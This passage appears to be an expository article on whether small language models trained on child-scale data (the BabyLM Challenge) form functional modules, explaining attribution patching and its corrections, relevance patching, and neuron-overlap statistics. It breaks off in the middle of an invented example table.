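# Functional modularity in small language models trained on child-scale data, and how it is measured

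## Child-scale language models and the meaning of modularity

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, usually by guessing the next word across a very large collection of writing. Child-scale language models learn in the same way from far less text, 10 to 100 million words, which is about what a child hears while learning a language. Linguists and psychologists use them to study how much of a language a general-purpose learner can pick up from that many words. Some researchers also look inside the networks to see whether one group of units handles, for example, subject-verb agreement while a different group handles questions about the physical world. A network that divides its work like this is modular. Klerings, Bartelt and Mueller (2024) reported in *Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Language Models Are Highly Modular* that child-scale models divide their work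 sharply, but whether this is right depends a good deal on how a module is defined.

### Word budgets and the BabyLM Challenge

Children differ widely in how much language they hear. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million words a month, with a rough ceiling of 30 to 40 million by age three. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain, 2025) puts the total by age 13 at probably under 100 million, while *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 200 million. *Linguistics in the Age of Language Models* (Salhan, 2025) equates 10 million words with one year of a child's life and 100 million with eight. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, since Frank's monthly range spans a factor of ten, the same as the difference between the 10-million-word and 100-million-word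 budgets.

Large models train on far more text. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports training two models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. A token is the unit a model reads, either a word or a fragment of one, and English averages roughly 1.3 tokens per word. At that rate, 33 trillion tokens is about 25 trillion words, some 250,000 times the larger child-scale budget. Token counts are hard to compare because each developer splits text differently. The 12.5 trillion tokens used to train the model in *Motif 3* (2026) would be more than 15 trillion under other developers' schemes. Child-scale work mostly avoids this problem by counting words.

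Most child-scale models come from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023. Its website lists three tracks for 2026. Strict-Small allows 10 million words of training text, and Strict allows 100 million. The new Multilingual track allows a 100-million-word mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese, adjusted for how much space each language needs to express the same content. Entrants may use the organisers' corpus or assemble their own.

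Earlier editions of the BabyLM challenge had separate tracks for models that learn from images as well as text and, in 2025, for models that learn from a larger model's feedback. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) merged both into the Strict tracks. Few teams had entered either one, no image-and-text entry had beaten the organisers' baseline models, and no feedback entry had beaten the ordinary Strict entries. The organisers still supply a corpus with images, in which captions replace half of the text.

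| Source | Kind of text | Words, text-only corpus | Words, corpus with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | Conversation with young children | 28.4M | 15M |
| Project Gutenberg | Children's stories | 25.5M | 13M |
| OpenSubtitles | Film subtitles | 21.8M | 10M |
| Simple English Wikipedia | Simplified encyclopedia articles | 15.3M | 7M |
| British National Corpus | Adult dialogue | 7.6M | 4M |
| Switchboard | Telephone conversation | 0.2M | under 1M |
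| Localized Narratives | Image captions | none | 27M |
| Conceptual Captions | Image captions | none | 23M |

"Child-scale" describes the quantity of training data and only loosely its content. Less than a third of the text-only corpus is the kind of talk a toddler hears. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, put the share of transcribed speech at 58 per cent, counting film subtitles. They also point out that CHILDES includes a good deal of what the children themselves said. Competitors have used even less child-directed speech. The winning entry of 2024 learned from a mixture with about 10 per cent, and the best Strict-Small entry of 2025 used none. Nobody has established the right proportion. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) describes corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words with 75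 per cent speech, which is closer to what a child hears.

The size of the training text understates how many words a model processes, because most models pass over the text several times. Since 2025 the BabyLM organisers have capped total exposure, including repeats, at 100 million words for Strict-Small and 1 billion for Strict, or about ten passes. They defend some repetition by arguing that people can go back to remembered language. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers offer no justification for this, and that a child hears each utterance once.

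### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers, the architecture also used in large language models. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, one of which, attention, moves information between positions in the text. It contains several parallel attention heads, each with its own learned rule for which other tokens to draw on. In "the keys to the cabinet are", a head might carry the plural feature of "keys" forward to where the verb is needed.

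The other part is a feed-forward block, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Its hidden layer consists of simple units, the MLP neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector *x* and passes it through a fixed curve *f*, which gives its activation:

*a* = *f*(*w* · *x* + *b*)

The unit then contributes its activation *a* times its own output vector. The weights *w*, the offset *b* and the output vector are all learned in training. In some newer designs, the hidden layer multiplies two weighted sums for each unit, but each unit still has one activation.

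Each part of the layer adds its result to the vector it receives, and the running total passed up through the layers is called the residual stream. Because the results are added, researchers can test a neuron by setting its activation to zero without changing the other contributions in that layer, although every later layer then receives a slightly different input.

After its last layer, the model converts the final vector into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials gives probabilities, so the gap between two logits fixes the odds between two continuations. If "are" scores 2 points above "is", the model rates "are" as *e*², or about seven, times as likely.

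Child-scale transformers are small by current standards. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Strict baseline with about 120 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The Strict-Small version has 31 million parameters and 6 heads per layer. GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model design that the challenge also uses as a baseline, has 3,072 MLP neurons in each of its 12 layers, so a complete census would cover fewer than 37,000 neurons.

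### Three meanings of "modular"

Engineers sometimes build modules into a model. In a mixture-of-experts model, they replace a layer's single MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and add a router that sends each token to a few of them. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for any given token. Child-scale work has also used this approach, and a mixture-of-experts model was among the 2025 winners. The experts are separate by design, but they don't necessarily correspond to different tasks. In its first few layers, DeepSeek-V4 assigns experts by applying a fixed formula to the token's identity number, regardless of whether the text is a poem or a proof.

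Researchers can also look for modules in the connections between neurons. They treat neurons as points and the weights between them as links of varying strength, then check whether the network falls into clusters with strong links inside and weak links between. Because this method uses only the weights, it requires no tasks or input text, but it also doesn't show what a cluster does or whether it has a single function.

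The third sense is functional, and the claim about child-scale models uses this one. A functional module is a set of components that supports one kind of task and matters little for others. These components may be in different layers and have no special links to one another. Klerings and colleagues use the word in this sense, for groups of neurons with specific functions. A functional module need not be visible in the architecture or the weights, so researchers have to find it by running the model on tasks and interfering with it.

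Neuropsychologists faced a similar problem with brains. Some patients with brain damage can no longer recognise faces but still recognise objects. That pattern alone doesn't show that the brain uses separate systems for the two, because recognising faces may be harder and so more easily impaired by general damage. But other patients can recognise faces and not objects, and a single difference in difficulty can't explain both patterns. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) calls this combination, known as a double dissociation, the gold standard for establishing modularity.

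The double dissociation test applies to a network almost unchanged. Ablation, the counterpart of brain damage, removes the information a component carries, for instance by setting its activation to zero. Let *D*(*S*, *t*) be the drop in performance on task *t* after ablating a set of neurons *S*. Sets *A* and *B* doubly dissociate tasks *a* and *b* if *D*(*A*, *a*) and *D*(*B*, *b*) are large while *D*(*A*, *b*) and *D*(*B*, *a*) stay near zero. The thresholds for "large" and "near zero" are matters of judgement, and a partial separation is still informative.

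Saha and colleagues observe that researchers usually measure selectivity instead, meaning that a neuron responds more to one function than to another. This is weaker evidence, because a neuron can respond strongly during a task that the model would perform just as well without it. They also object to treating single neurons as the only possible units of a module, since a function might occupy a direction in the activations that involves many neurons.

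### Formal and functional competence

Any claim about functional modules presupposes a list of functions. The broadest division in this literature comes from Mahowald and colleagues, who in 2024 separated formal linguistic competence, the command of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the use of language to reason about the world. The human case gives some reason to expect the two to come apart. Some people with severe aphasia have lost most of their grammar and can still do arithmetic or play chess. (The word "functional" does double duty here. A functional module may serve grammar just as well as reasoning.)

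The BabyLM Challenge tests both grammar and functional competence. For grammar it relies mainly on BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect that makes one grammatical and the other not. Given "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", a model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. EWoK tests world knowledge in a similar way, by checking whether a model finds a sentence more probable after a context that makes it plausible than after one that does not. Salhan treats SuperGLUE, a set of question-answering and inference tasks for which models get extra training, as a proxy for functional competence. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports that the 2026 evaluation also includes entity tracking, where the model must work out what a box contains after several items have moved in and out.

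Child-scale models are much better at grammar than at world knowledge. Salhan reproduces results from the 2024 challenge in which BabyLlama scored 69.8 per cent on BLiMP, a grammar test, and 50.7 on EWoK, a test of world knowledge. LTG-BERT scored 60.6 and 48.9. Guessing gives 50 on either test. This gap complicates any search for modules, because a method that ranks neurons by importance will return a top-ranked set for EWoK whether or not the model can do EWoK. If that set differs from the grammar neurons, the difference may reflect little more than the words in the test items.

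### Why the question matters

Much of the interest in modularity comes from an old argument about how children learn language. Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus holds that the speech a child hears is compatible with indefinitely many grammars, so children must bring language-specific constraints with them. A standard transformer has no such constraints built in. If one still develops separate machinery for grammar from 100 million words, that separation can be learned from the input, whether or not children learn it that way. Salhan also reports Fox and Katzir's view that language models cannot serve as scientific theories of language because they are inherently non-modular. Finding functional modules would cast doubt on that premise, though neurons tied to a benchmark task are very different from the separate mental faculties that linguists usually have in mind.

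Researchers disagree about how far these models can be compared with children. Rozner and colleagues tested whether models distinguish "it was so cold that the pipes froze" from the similar-looking "I was so sure that the pipes froze", where "so" is optional. On a scale where 50 is chance, the best 100-million-word model scored 93.5, against 99.4 for a model trained on some 30 billion words. It scored only 55.3 on telling figurative from literal uses of idioms. These networks therefore contain real grammatical knowledge to locate, though it has gaps. But Frank found that children and models accumulate knowledge differently. He estimated an exponent for how quickly word learning accelerates, where 1 means that each new exposure counts as much as the last. The estimates were between 10.6 and 13.3 for children and around 1 for models trained on 24 million words of CHILDES. Finding a module in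 a transformer is thus rather weak evidence about children, although it is evidence about what can be learned from the data.

Small networks and small training sets may affect modularity in opposite ways. A network with few neurons has less room to set some aside for each task, which favours sharing. A network trained on little data may never find the regularity that two tasks have in common, and may handle each with a separate set of word patterns. Feng and Frank (2026) offer some support for the second possibility in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*. They trained small models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes and measured how well each model predicted the speech in the other homes. A simple program that counts sequences of up to five words reproduced much of the pattern, with a correlation of 0.91. This suggests that an apparent task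 module could be specific to the task's vocabulary. However, each training set was a hundredth the size of the smaller BabyLM budget, so the result may not hold at 10 million words.

Modularity also has practical value. If a model keeps its functions apart, an engineer can study or alter one of them without disturbing the rest, and testing whether this works takes little compute in a small model. Klerings and colleagues do not call high modularity good or bad in itself. Separate neurons make it easier to repair one function in isolation, but a network that uses a different set for every closely related task may have failed to generalise.

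## How attribution patching scores each neuron

To look for functional modules, researchers first score every neuron by how much a given task depends on it. The most direct method is activation patching, which replaces the neuron's activation with its value on a different input and measures how much the model's answer changes. This takes a separate run of the model for every neuron, so most studies use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together from a gradient. Klerings and colleagues used a version of it on their child-scale models. The estimates are usually close for MLP neurons but can be badly wrong, and the ranking of neurons also depends on several choices the researcher makes.

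### Patching one neuron

Klerings and colleagues give an example from BLiMP in which the prompt "The books about Galileo" should continue with "are" and not "is". In items like this one, the two sentences share an opening and differ at the verb. Patching requires a different kind of minimal pair, made of two openings that take different verbs, such as "The books about Galileo" and "The book about Galileo". These prompts differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so any difference between the model's activations on them must come from that change.

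The next step is to choose an output measure *m*. The usual choice is the logit difference, the raw score for the correct answer minus the raw score for the wrong one:

*m* = logit("are") − logit("is")

A neuron that raises both logits equally leaves *m* unchanged, so *m* reflects the choice between the two verbs rather than any general tendency to predict verbs. *m* also equals the difference between the two verbs' log probabilities.

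The model then runs on both prompts, and the researcher records each neuron's activation, *x* on the original and *x*′ on the counterfactual. For the patch itself, the model runs on the original prompt again with one neuron's activation overwritten by *x*′. The later layers compute as usual from the altered value. The resulting change in the output measure is the neuron's indirect effect:

*IE* = *m*(with *x*′ patched in) − *m*(original)

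As a made-up example, suppose *m* is 3.0 on the original prompt. Patching lowers one neuron's activation from 1.2 to 0.2, and *m* falls to 2.6. The indirect effect is −0.4, so the neuron's response to the plural contributed 0.4 logits in favor of "are".

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, treat activation patching as the gold standard because it measures a real intervention. But it tests each neuron alone, so if two neurons carry the same information and either one is enough, patching one changes little and both get low scores. For a similar reason, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, warn that circuits built from activation-patching scores are imperfect. Attribution patching has the same weakness even when it estimates those scores accurately.

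### One gradient for all neurons

Nanda (2023) points out in *Attribution Patching* that each patch requires one forward pass through the model, so patching becomes impractical when the patches are fine-grained or the model is large. Patching each of the roughly 37,000 MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 prompt pairs would take about 37 million forward passes. Patching each word position separately would take several times more.

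Attribution patching replaces the intervention with a straight-line estimate:

*IE* ≈ (∂*m*/∂*x*) · (*x*′ − *x*)

The first factor is the gradient, the rate at which *m* changes as the activation changes, measured on the original prompt. The second is how much the patch would change the activation. If the gradient in the invented example is 0.35, the estimate is 0.35 × (0.2 − 1.2) = −0.35, while the true effect is −0.4.

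A neuron needs both factors to score highly. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a similar agreement example. Many neurons may respond differently to "book" and "books" without affecting the verb, so their gradients are near zero. Others may affect the verb but have the same activation on both prompts, so the second factor is zero.

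The method takes little compute because backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes gradients during training, gives the gradient for every neuron in the network in one backward pass. It starts from *m* and works down through the layers, reusing the gradients from the layer above at each step. Recording *x* and *x*′ takes one forward pass on each prompt, so each pair needs three passes in total, and 1,000 pairs need 3,000 passes instead of 37 million.

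Researchers then average each neuron's scores over all the pairs for a task or, like Han and colleagues, add them up, which gives the same ranking. Positive and negative scores can cancel. A neuron that raises *m* by 0.4 on half the pairs and lowers it by 0.4 on the rest averages zero, although it affects *m* on every pair. Zhang and Wang avoid this in their rankings of attention heads by averaging the absolute values of the scores, but then random fluctuations don't cancel either. The ranking can also change with the sample of pairs.

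### Choices that change the ranking

Studies differ in how they treat the sign of a score. The formula above, taken from Klerings and colleagues, gives a negative score to a neuron that supports the correct answer, because patching it lowers *m*. Han and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so the same neuron gets a positive score. They keep only positive scores, while Klerings and colleagues count large effects of either sign. Hanna and colleagues also use absolute values. They point out that selecting the highest signed scores would give a circuit that performs better but discard components that matter because they work against the correct answer. Neurons that hinder the task can therefore be listed among the top neurons in one study and excluded in another, which makes overlap figures hard to compare.

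A neuron's score also depends on the position in the text, because the neuron has a separate activation at every token, and "books" comes well before the model has to choose a verb. Han and colleagues score neurons only at the last token of the prompt. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), Yao, Boguraev and colleagues score them at the subject noun when they want to find the neurons that register its number. Scoring at the last token misses those neurons, because attention has already carried their information forward. Patching position by position also requires the prompts in a pair to line up token by token. Han and colleagues drop pairs whose prompts have different numbers of tokens, and Yao and colleagues use only nouns and verbs that are single tokens.

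The replacement value *x*′ can be the neuron's activation on a counterfactual prompt, its average activation, or zero. With zero, the score measures the neuron's whole contribution, including the part that is the same for singular and plural. A neuron that is equally active on "book" and "books" therefore always scores zero with the counterfactual replacement but may score highly with the zero replacement. In practice the choice may matter little. When Yao and colleagues compared these two replacements, the top 50 neurons were in the same order, and 944 of the top 1,024 were the same. Their sentences all followed a few templates, though, and the choice might matter more on a benchmark with more varied items. Klerings and colleagues describe all three options but list no counterfactual partners for their example prompts, so it is hard to tell exactly what contrast their scores reflect.

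The most awkward choice arises when the answer is longer than one token. Many benchmark items compare whole sentences. For these, Klerings and colleagues add up the logits of all the tokens in the correct sentence and subtract the total for the wrong one. Unlike the difference between two verbs at one position, this does not equal a difference in log probability. The log probability of a sentence is

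log *p*(sentence) = Σ (logit*ₜ* − log *Zₜ*)

where *Zₜ* is the sum of all the exponentiated logits at position *t*. When "are" and "is" compete at the same position, *Z* is the same for both and cancels. Two different sentences have different values of *Z*, and a sum of logits leaves them out. A neuron that raises every logit at some position in one sentence thus gets a score without changing any probability, and a longer sentence contributes more terms.

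Klerings and colleagues also put both sentences in the same prompt, so the first can influence the second. They randomize the order to average this out. They acknowledge that the measure does not capture the model's behaviour accurately, and they rely on how it changes rather than on its value. But they score grammar with single tokens and world knowledge with sums over whole sentences, so some of the difference between the two sets of top neurons could come from how they were scored.

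### How a gradient can mislead

Attribution patching uses the slope at the original activation, so it can be inaccurate when the patch moves the activation far from there. Suppose *m* = tanh(*x*), an S-shaped curve that is steep near zero and almost flat beyond about 2, and the activation *x* is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. The true effect of the patch is tanh(0) − tanh(3) = −0.995. The slope at 3 is only 0.0099, so attribution patching gives 0.0099 × (0 − 3) = −0.030. The neuron controls nearly the whole output, but its score is about 3% of the true effect, so it would probably be missing from any list of top neurons.

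Starting from the counterfactual prompt produces the opposite error, an overestimate. The slope there is 1, so the estimated effect of moving from 0 to 3 is 3, while the true effect is 0.995.

Integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the slope along the path between the two activations:

*IE* ≈ (*x*′ − *x*) · average of ∂*m*/∂*x* at *n* points between *x* and *x*′

With five steps, the midpoints are 2.7, 2.1, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3. The slopes there are 0.018, 0.058, 0.181, 0.487 and 0.915, which average 0.332. Multiplying by −3 gives −0.995, correct to three decimal places. With so few points, their placement affects the result. Hanna and colleagues also use five steps, but their formula takes the slope at the end of each step that is closer to the original prompt. Here that gives −0.697, which is much less accurate but still enough to show that the neuron matters.

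In a real network, the researcher also has to decide what moves along the path. If one neuron moves and everything else stays fixed, the average slope approaches the exact indirect effect as the number of steps grows. But this takes several passes for each neuron, which is more work than patching it directly, so the method is useful mainly as a standard for comparison. The practical version moves everything together. Hanna and colleagues blend the vectors that represent the two prompts at the network's input and compute gradients at each blend, so the amount of computation no longer depends on the number of components. Zhang and Wang point out, though, that each score then includes some of the effect of other components moving at the same time.

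Hanna and colleagues tested this version on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, scoring the connections between components. The resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those from a single gradient, though circuits from activation patching were sometimes better. Klerings and colleagues also report using integrated gradients, but the formula they print uses a single gradient.

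### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang measured these errors in five families of models with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. They write the true effect as a Taylor series, where *δ* is the change in activation:

true effect = gradient · *δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* + remainder

*H* is the Hessian, which contains the second derivatives of *m* and describes how the slope changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The second term is usually the largest part of what it leaves out, and computing it takes one additional backward pass. Adding it to the estimate gives the corrected score. In their timings, the correction took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

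The same term provides a warning sign. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score:

*R* = |*δ*ᵀ*Hδ*| / (2 |gradient · *δ*|)

A value near zero means the estimate is probably sound, and a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In a test on 3,600 attention heads and neurons, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. Only 36 per cent of the components it flagged had errors that large, which is acceptable for a screening test because the researcher can recheck the flagged components.

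For the tanh example, *R* is 2.99, so the screening test would detect the problem. The correction works less well, because a second-order curve fitted at *x* = 3 still can't match tanh all the way to zero. Zhang and Wang therefore also offer a version that divides the path into several steps and corrects each one.

| Method, applied to tanh from *x* = 3 to *x*′ = 0 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching, one gradient | −0.030 |
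| One second-order correction | −0.118 |
| Integrated gradients, five end-of-step points | −0.697 |
| Second-order correction in five steps | −0.977 |
| Integrated gradients, five midpoints | −0.995 |
| True effect | −0.995 |

Zhang and Wang's main theoretical claim in *When Attribution Patching Lies* is that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and little from the curvature of the patched unit. The curvature they measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with local curvature alone produced errors above 750 per cent, worse than leaving it uncorrected.

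Their results for MLP neurons fit this account less well. A researcher can patch a neuron just before its fixed curve *f* or just after it. In Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2 per cent before the curve and 4.3 per cent after it. Both patches have the same true effect, because replacing the input to *f* also replaces its output, and the network beyond the neuron is identical. Most of the additional error must therefore come from treating *f* as a straight line. By the chain rule, with *z* as the input to *f* and *a* as its output,

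d²*m*/d*z*² = *f*″(*z*) · d*m*/d*a* + *f*′(*z*)² · d²*m*/d*a*²

and the small error after the curve implies that the second term is usually minor. The local correction that Zhang and Wang tested uses *f*″ without multiplying it by d*m*/d*a*, which may explain why it did so badly. Their explanation is more convincing for attention heads, which have no such curve of their own between the patch and the rest of the network.

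The modularity studies by Han and colleagues and by Yao and colleagues both score neurons after the curve, where a single gradient is already accurate. There, the correction reduced the median error only from 4.3 to 4.0 per cent in Pythia-410M and from 6.2 to 6.1 per cent in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Before the curve, it reduced the error from 35.2 to 11.7 per cent in Pythia-410M and from 32.8 to 12.1 per cent in GPT-2 Small.

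However, a median can hide large errors in the few components that matter most. Zhang and Wang checked this for attention heads, including on a task where a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary". For the five most important heads in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching was off by an average of 18 per cent of the full range of true effects. The five-step correction reduced the average error to 3 per cent. One head that responds to repeated words ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which estimated its effect as 0.174 instead of 0.765. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the head's rank to 12th. Zhang and Wang do not report a similar check for the top neurons.

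The correction can also increase the error. For the same task in Pythia-410M, the one-step version raised the error for the top heads from 22 to 47 per cent, because the patch moved the activations too far for a second-order estimate. Using five steps reduced the error to 18 per cent. On factual questions, the error remained large with every method. In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, it fell only from 52 to 41 per cent.

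### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) presents Relevance Patching, which keeps the change in activation, *x*′ − *x*, but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The calculation still works backwards from *m* but treats some parts of the network as constants. It holds fixed the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the scale in the layers that rescale activations. Many transformers use an activation function of the form *x* · Φ(*x*), where Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and RelP holds Φ(*x*) at its current value. RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

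The tanh example shows how RelP can avoid the vanishing gradient. Writing tanh(*x*) as *x* times tanh(*x*)/*x* and holding the second factor fixed gives a coefficient of 0.332 at *x* = 3. Multiplying this by the change in activation, −3, gives the exact effect, −0.995. The match depends on the counterfactual activation being zero, and for other values the rule is an approximation. If *x*′ were 1, it would give −0.663, while the true effect is −0.233.

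Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with activation patching on 100 prompt pairs from the Mary-and-John task. For the outputs of the MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Because this result is for the output of a whole MLP block, it does not show that attribution patching fails for the single neurons inside one. Zhang and Wang found small median errors for single neurons, but left RelP out of their comparison because it works at a different level of detail.

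Yao and colleagues applied RelP to single neurons in a study of subject-verb agreement in Pythia models. In the 1-billion-parameter model, they tested how much the ranking of neurons depended on whether a neuron gets credit for effects that pass through later MLP blocks. The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024, so a short list of top neurons depends much less on this choice than a long one. They use the scores to find candidate neurons, which they then test by direct intervention.

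### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, compares methods for finding circuits. Each method scores the model's components. The evaluator uses the scores to build circuits of increasing size and measures how much of the model's behaviour each circuit keeps. Han and colleagues cite MIB's results as evidence that attribution patching performs near the state of the art. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark in which two additions worked particularly well, combining several methods and filtering out components whose contribution was unstable.

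Zhang and Wang ran three of the methods described above on six combinations of model and task. MIB uses two measures, CPR and CMD. CPR selects connections by signed score and measures how much performance the circuits recover, so higher is better. It can exceed 1, because leaving out harmful connections may make a circuit perform better than the full model. CMD selects connections by absolute score and measures how far the circuits' behaviour departs from the full model's, so lower is better.

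| Model and task | CPR, one gradient | CPR, integrated gradients | CPR, five-step correction | CMD, one gradient | CMD, integrated gradients | CMD, five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, Mary and John | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Mary and John | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.027 |
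| Gemma-2-2B, Mary and John | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, school science | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.017 |

Integrated gradients does better than a single gradient on CPR in all six cases, but worse on CMD in all three Gemma cases. The five-step correction has the best result on both measures in five of the six cases. Zhang and Wang computed each connection's own second-order term separately for that correction. A quicker calculation for all components at once would also include the interactions between them, so the table does not show how well it would do.

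These results concern connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so they are only indirect evidence about neuron rankings. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which trains a model to produce the scores, extends the benchmark to individual MLP neurons. It also reports that disagreements between methods on MIB come mainly from the MLP blocks, the part of the network that the modularity studies examine.

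Child-scale models are small enough that researchers can patch each neuron directly instead of approximating its effect. Yao and colleagues report that testing one intervention on an evaluation set, typically 192 sentence pairs, takes one or two seconds in their 1-billion-parameter model. At that speed, patching every MLP neuron in a network the size of GPT-2 Small would take 10 to 20 hours per task on a single graphics processor, and a smaller model should run faster.

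## How neuron scores become a measure of modularity

An attribution score estimates how much one neuron matters for one task. To measure modularity, researchers take the highest-scoring neurons for each task and count how many two tasks share. In a modular network, related tasks should share many of their top neurons and unrelated tasks few. Klerings and colleagues kept 100 neurons per subtask and based most of their argument on these counts. Researchers also need a causal check, removing one task's neurons and testing the network on other tasks, because the counts don't measure what the network would lose without those neurons.

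### Counting shared neurons

Let *A* and *B* be the sets of the *k* highest-scoring neurons for two tasks. Top-neuron overlap, *p*, is the share of either set that also belongs to the other:

*p* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / *k*

The Jaccard index, *J*, divides the same number of shared neurons by the number that belong to at least one of the sets:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Two sets of *k* neurons that share *pk* of them contain 2*k* − *pk* different neurons, so for equal sets

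*J* = *p* / (2 − *p*)

If two sets of 100 neurons share 20, *p* is 20 per cent, but together they contain 180 different neurons, so *J* is only 11 per cent. If they share 70, *J* is 54 per cent. Both measures rank pairs of tasks in the same order, so the difference matters mainly when comparing studies. Klerings and colleagues report an overlap of about 20 per cent for some pairs of grammar subtasks. Han and colleagues report an average Jaccard index of 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain, which looks lower but corresponds to an overlap of about 23 per cent.

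The conversion fails when the sets differ in size. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) took the smallest circuit that kept at least 85 per cent of the model's performance on each task. The average circuit contained 0.71 per cent of the model's connections for subject-verb agreement and 3.00 per cent for recalling the colours of objects. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their Jaccard index would be only 0.71/3.00, or 24 per cent. Hanna and colleagues therefore also use recall, the share of one circuit that the other contains, which would be 100 per cent in that case. Recall has the opposite bias, because a large circuit can contain much of a small one even when the two tasks have little in common.

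None of these measures accounts for how much each neuron matters. *p* would be the same whether two tasks shared 20 neurons that had large effects on both or 20 that barely made either list. Hanna and colleagues tried weighting each neuron by its score in pilot experiments, but nearly every pair of tasks came out equally similar. They blame the attribution scores, which are better for ranking components than for estimating the size of their effects.

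Overlap also has a practical ceiling well below 100 per cent. If a researcher splits one task's items in half and ranks the neurons on each half, the two lists will differ somewhat by chance. Suppose they share 40 per cent of their top neurons. An overlap of 20 per cent between two different tasks would then be half the overlap between two halves of the same task. It would be much weaker evidence than it first appears that the two tasks use different neurons.

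### The overlap expected by chance

Suppose a small text model has six layers of 3,072 MLP neurons, or 18,432 in total. If two tasks each drew 100 neurons at random, each neuron in one set would have a 100 in 18,432 chance of being in the other. The expected number of shared neurons is

*k*² / *N* = 100² / 18,432 ≈ 0.54

An overlap of 20 neurons is therefore about 37 times the chance level, but it still leaves 80 per cent of each set unshared. The same figure can support either the claim that two tasks share mechanisms or the claim that they are mostly separate. Klerings and colleagues draw both conclusions, describing neuron sharing within each benchmark while also emphasising that slightly different subtasks use separate mechanisms.

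The hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, gives the probability of sharing exactly *s* neurons:

P(*s*) = C(*k*, *s*) · C(*N* − *k*, *k* − *s*) / C(*N*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* items from *n*. In this model, two random sets share no neurons 58 per cent of the time and share four or more only 0.2 per cent of the time. A statistically significant overlap is therefore no evidence against modularity, because the overlap between two tasks would be significant at the 1 per cent level even if they shared only 4 of their top 100 neurons.

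The calculation also assumes that every neuron is equally likely to reach the top 100, which is unrealistic because some neurons affect almost every prediction and others have little effect on any task. If only 2,000 of the 18,432 neurons had a realistic chance of reaching the top 100, two unrelated tasks would share five neurons by chance, and an overlap of 20 would be four times the chance level instead of 37 times. Hanna and colleagues similarly note that nearly all the overlaps they found are significant, but that this depends on assuming a random circuit draws its connections uniformly. The overlap between unrelated tasks in the same network is a more useful baseline, since it already reflects any neurons that matter for every task.

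### How many neurons to keep

The choice of *k* can determine whether a network looks modular. Here are the top eight neurons for each of three tasks, in order of importance, in an invented network of 40 neurons.

| Task | Top eight neurons, by number |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement ("the keys are") | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Determiner-noun agreement ("these keys") | 2, 1, 9, 3, 5, 10, 7, 8 |
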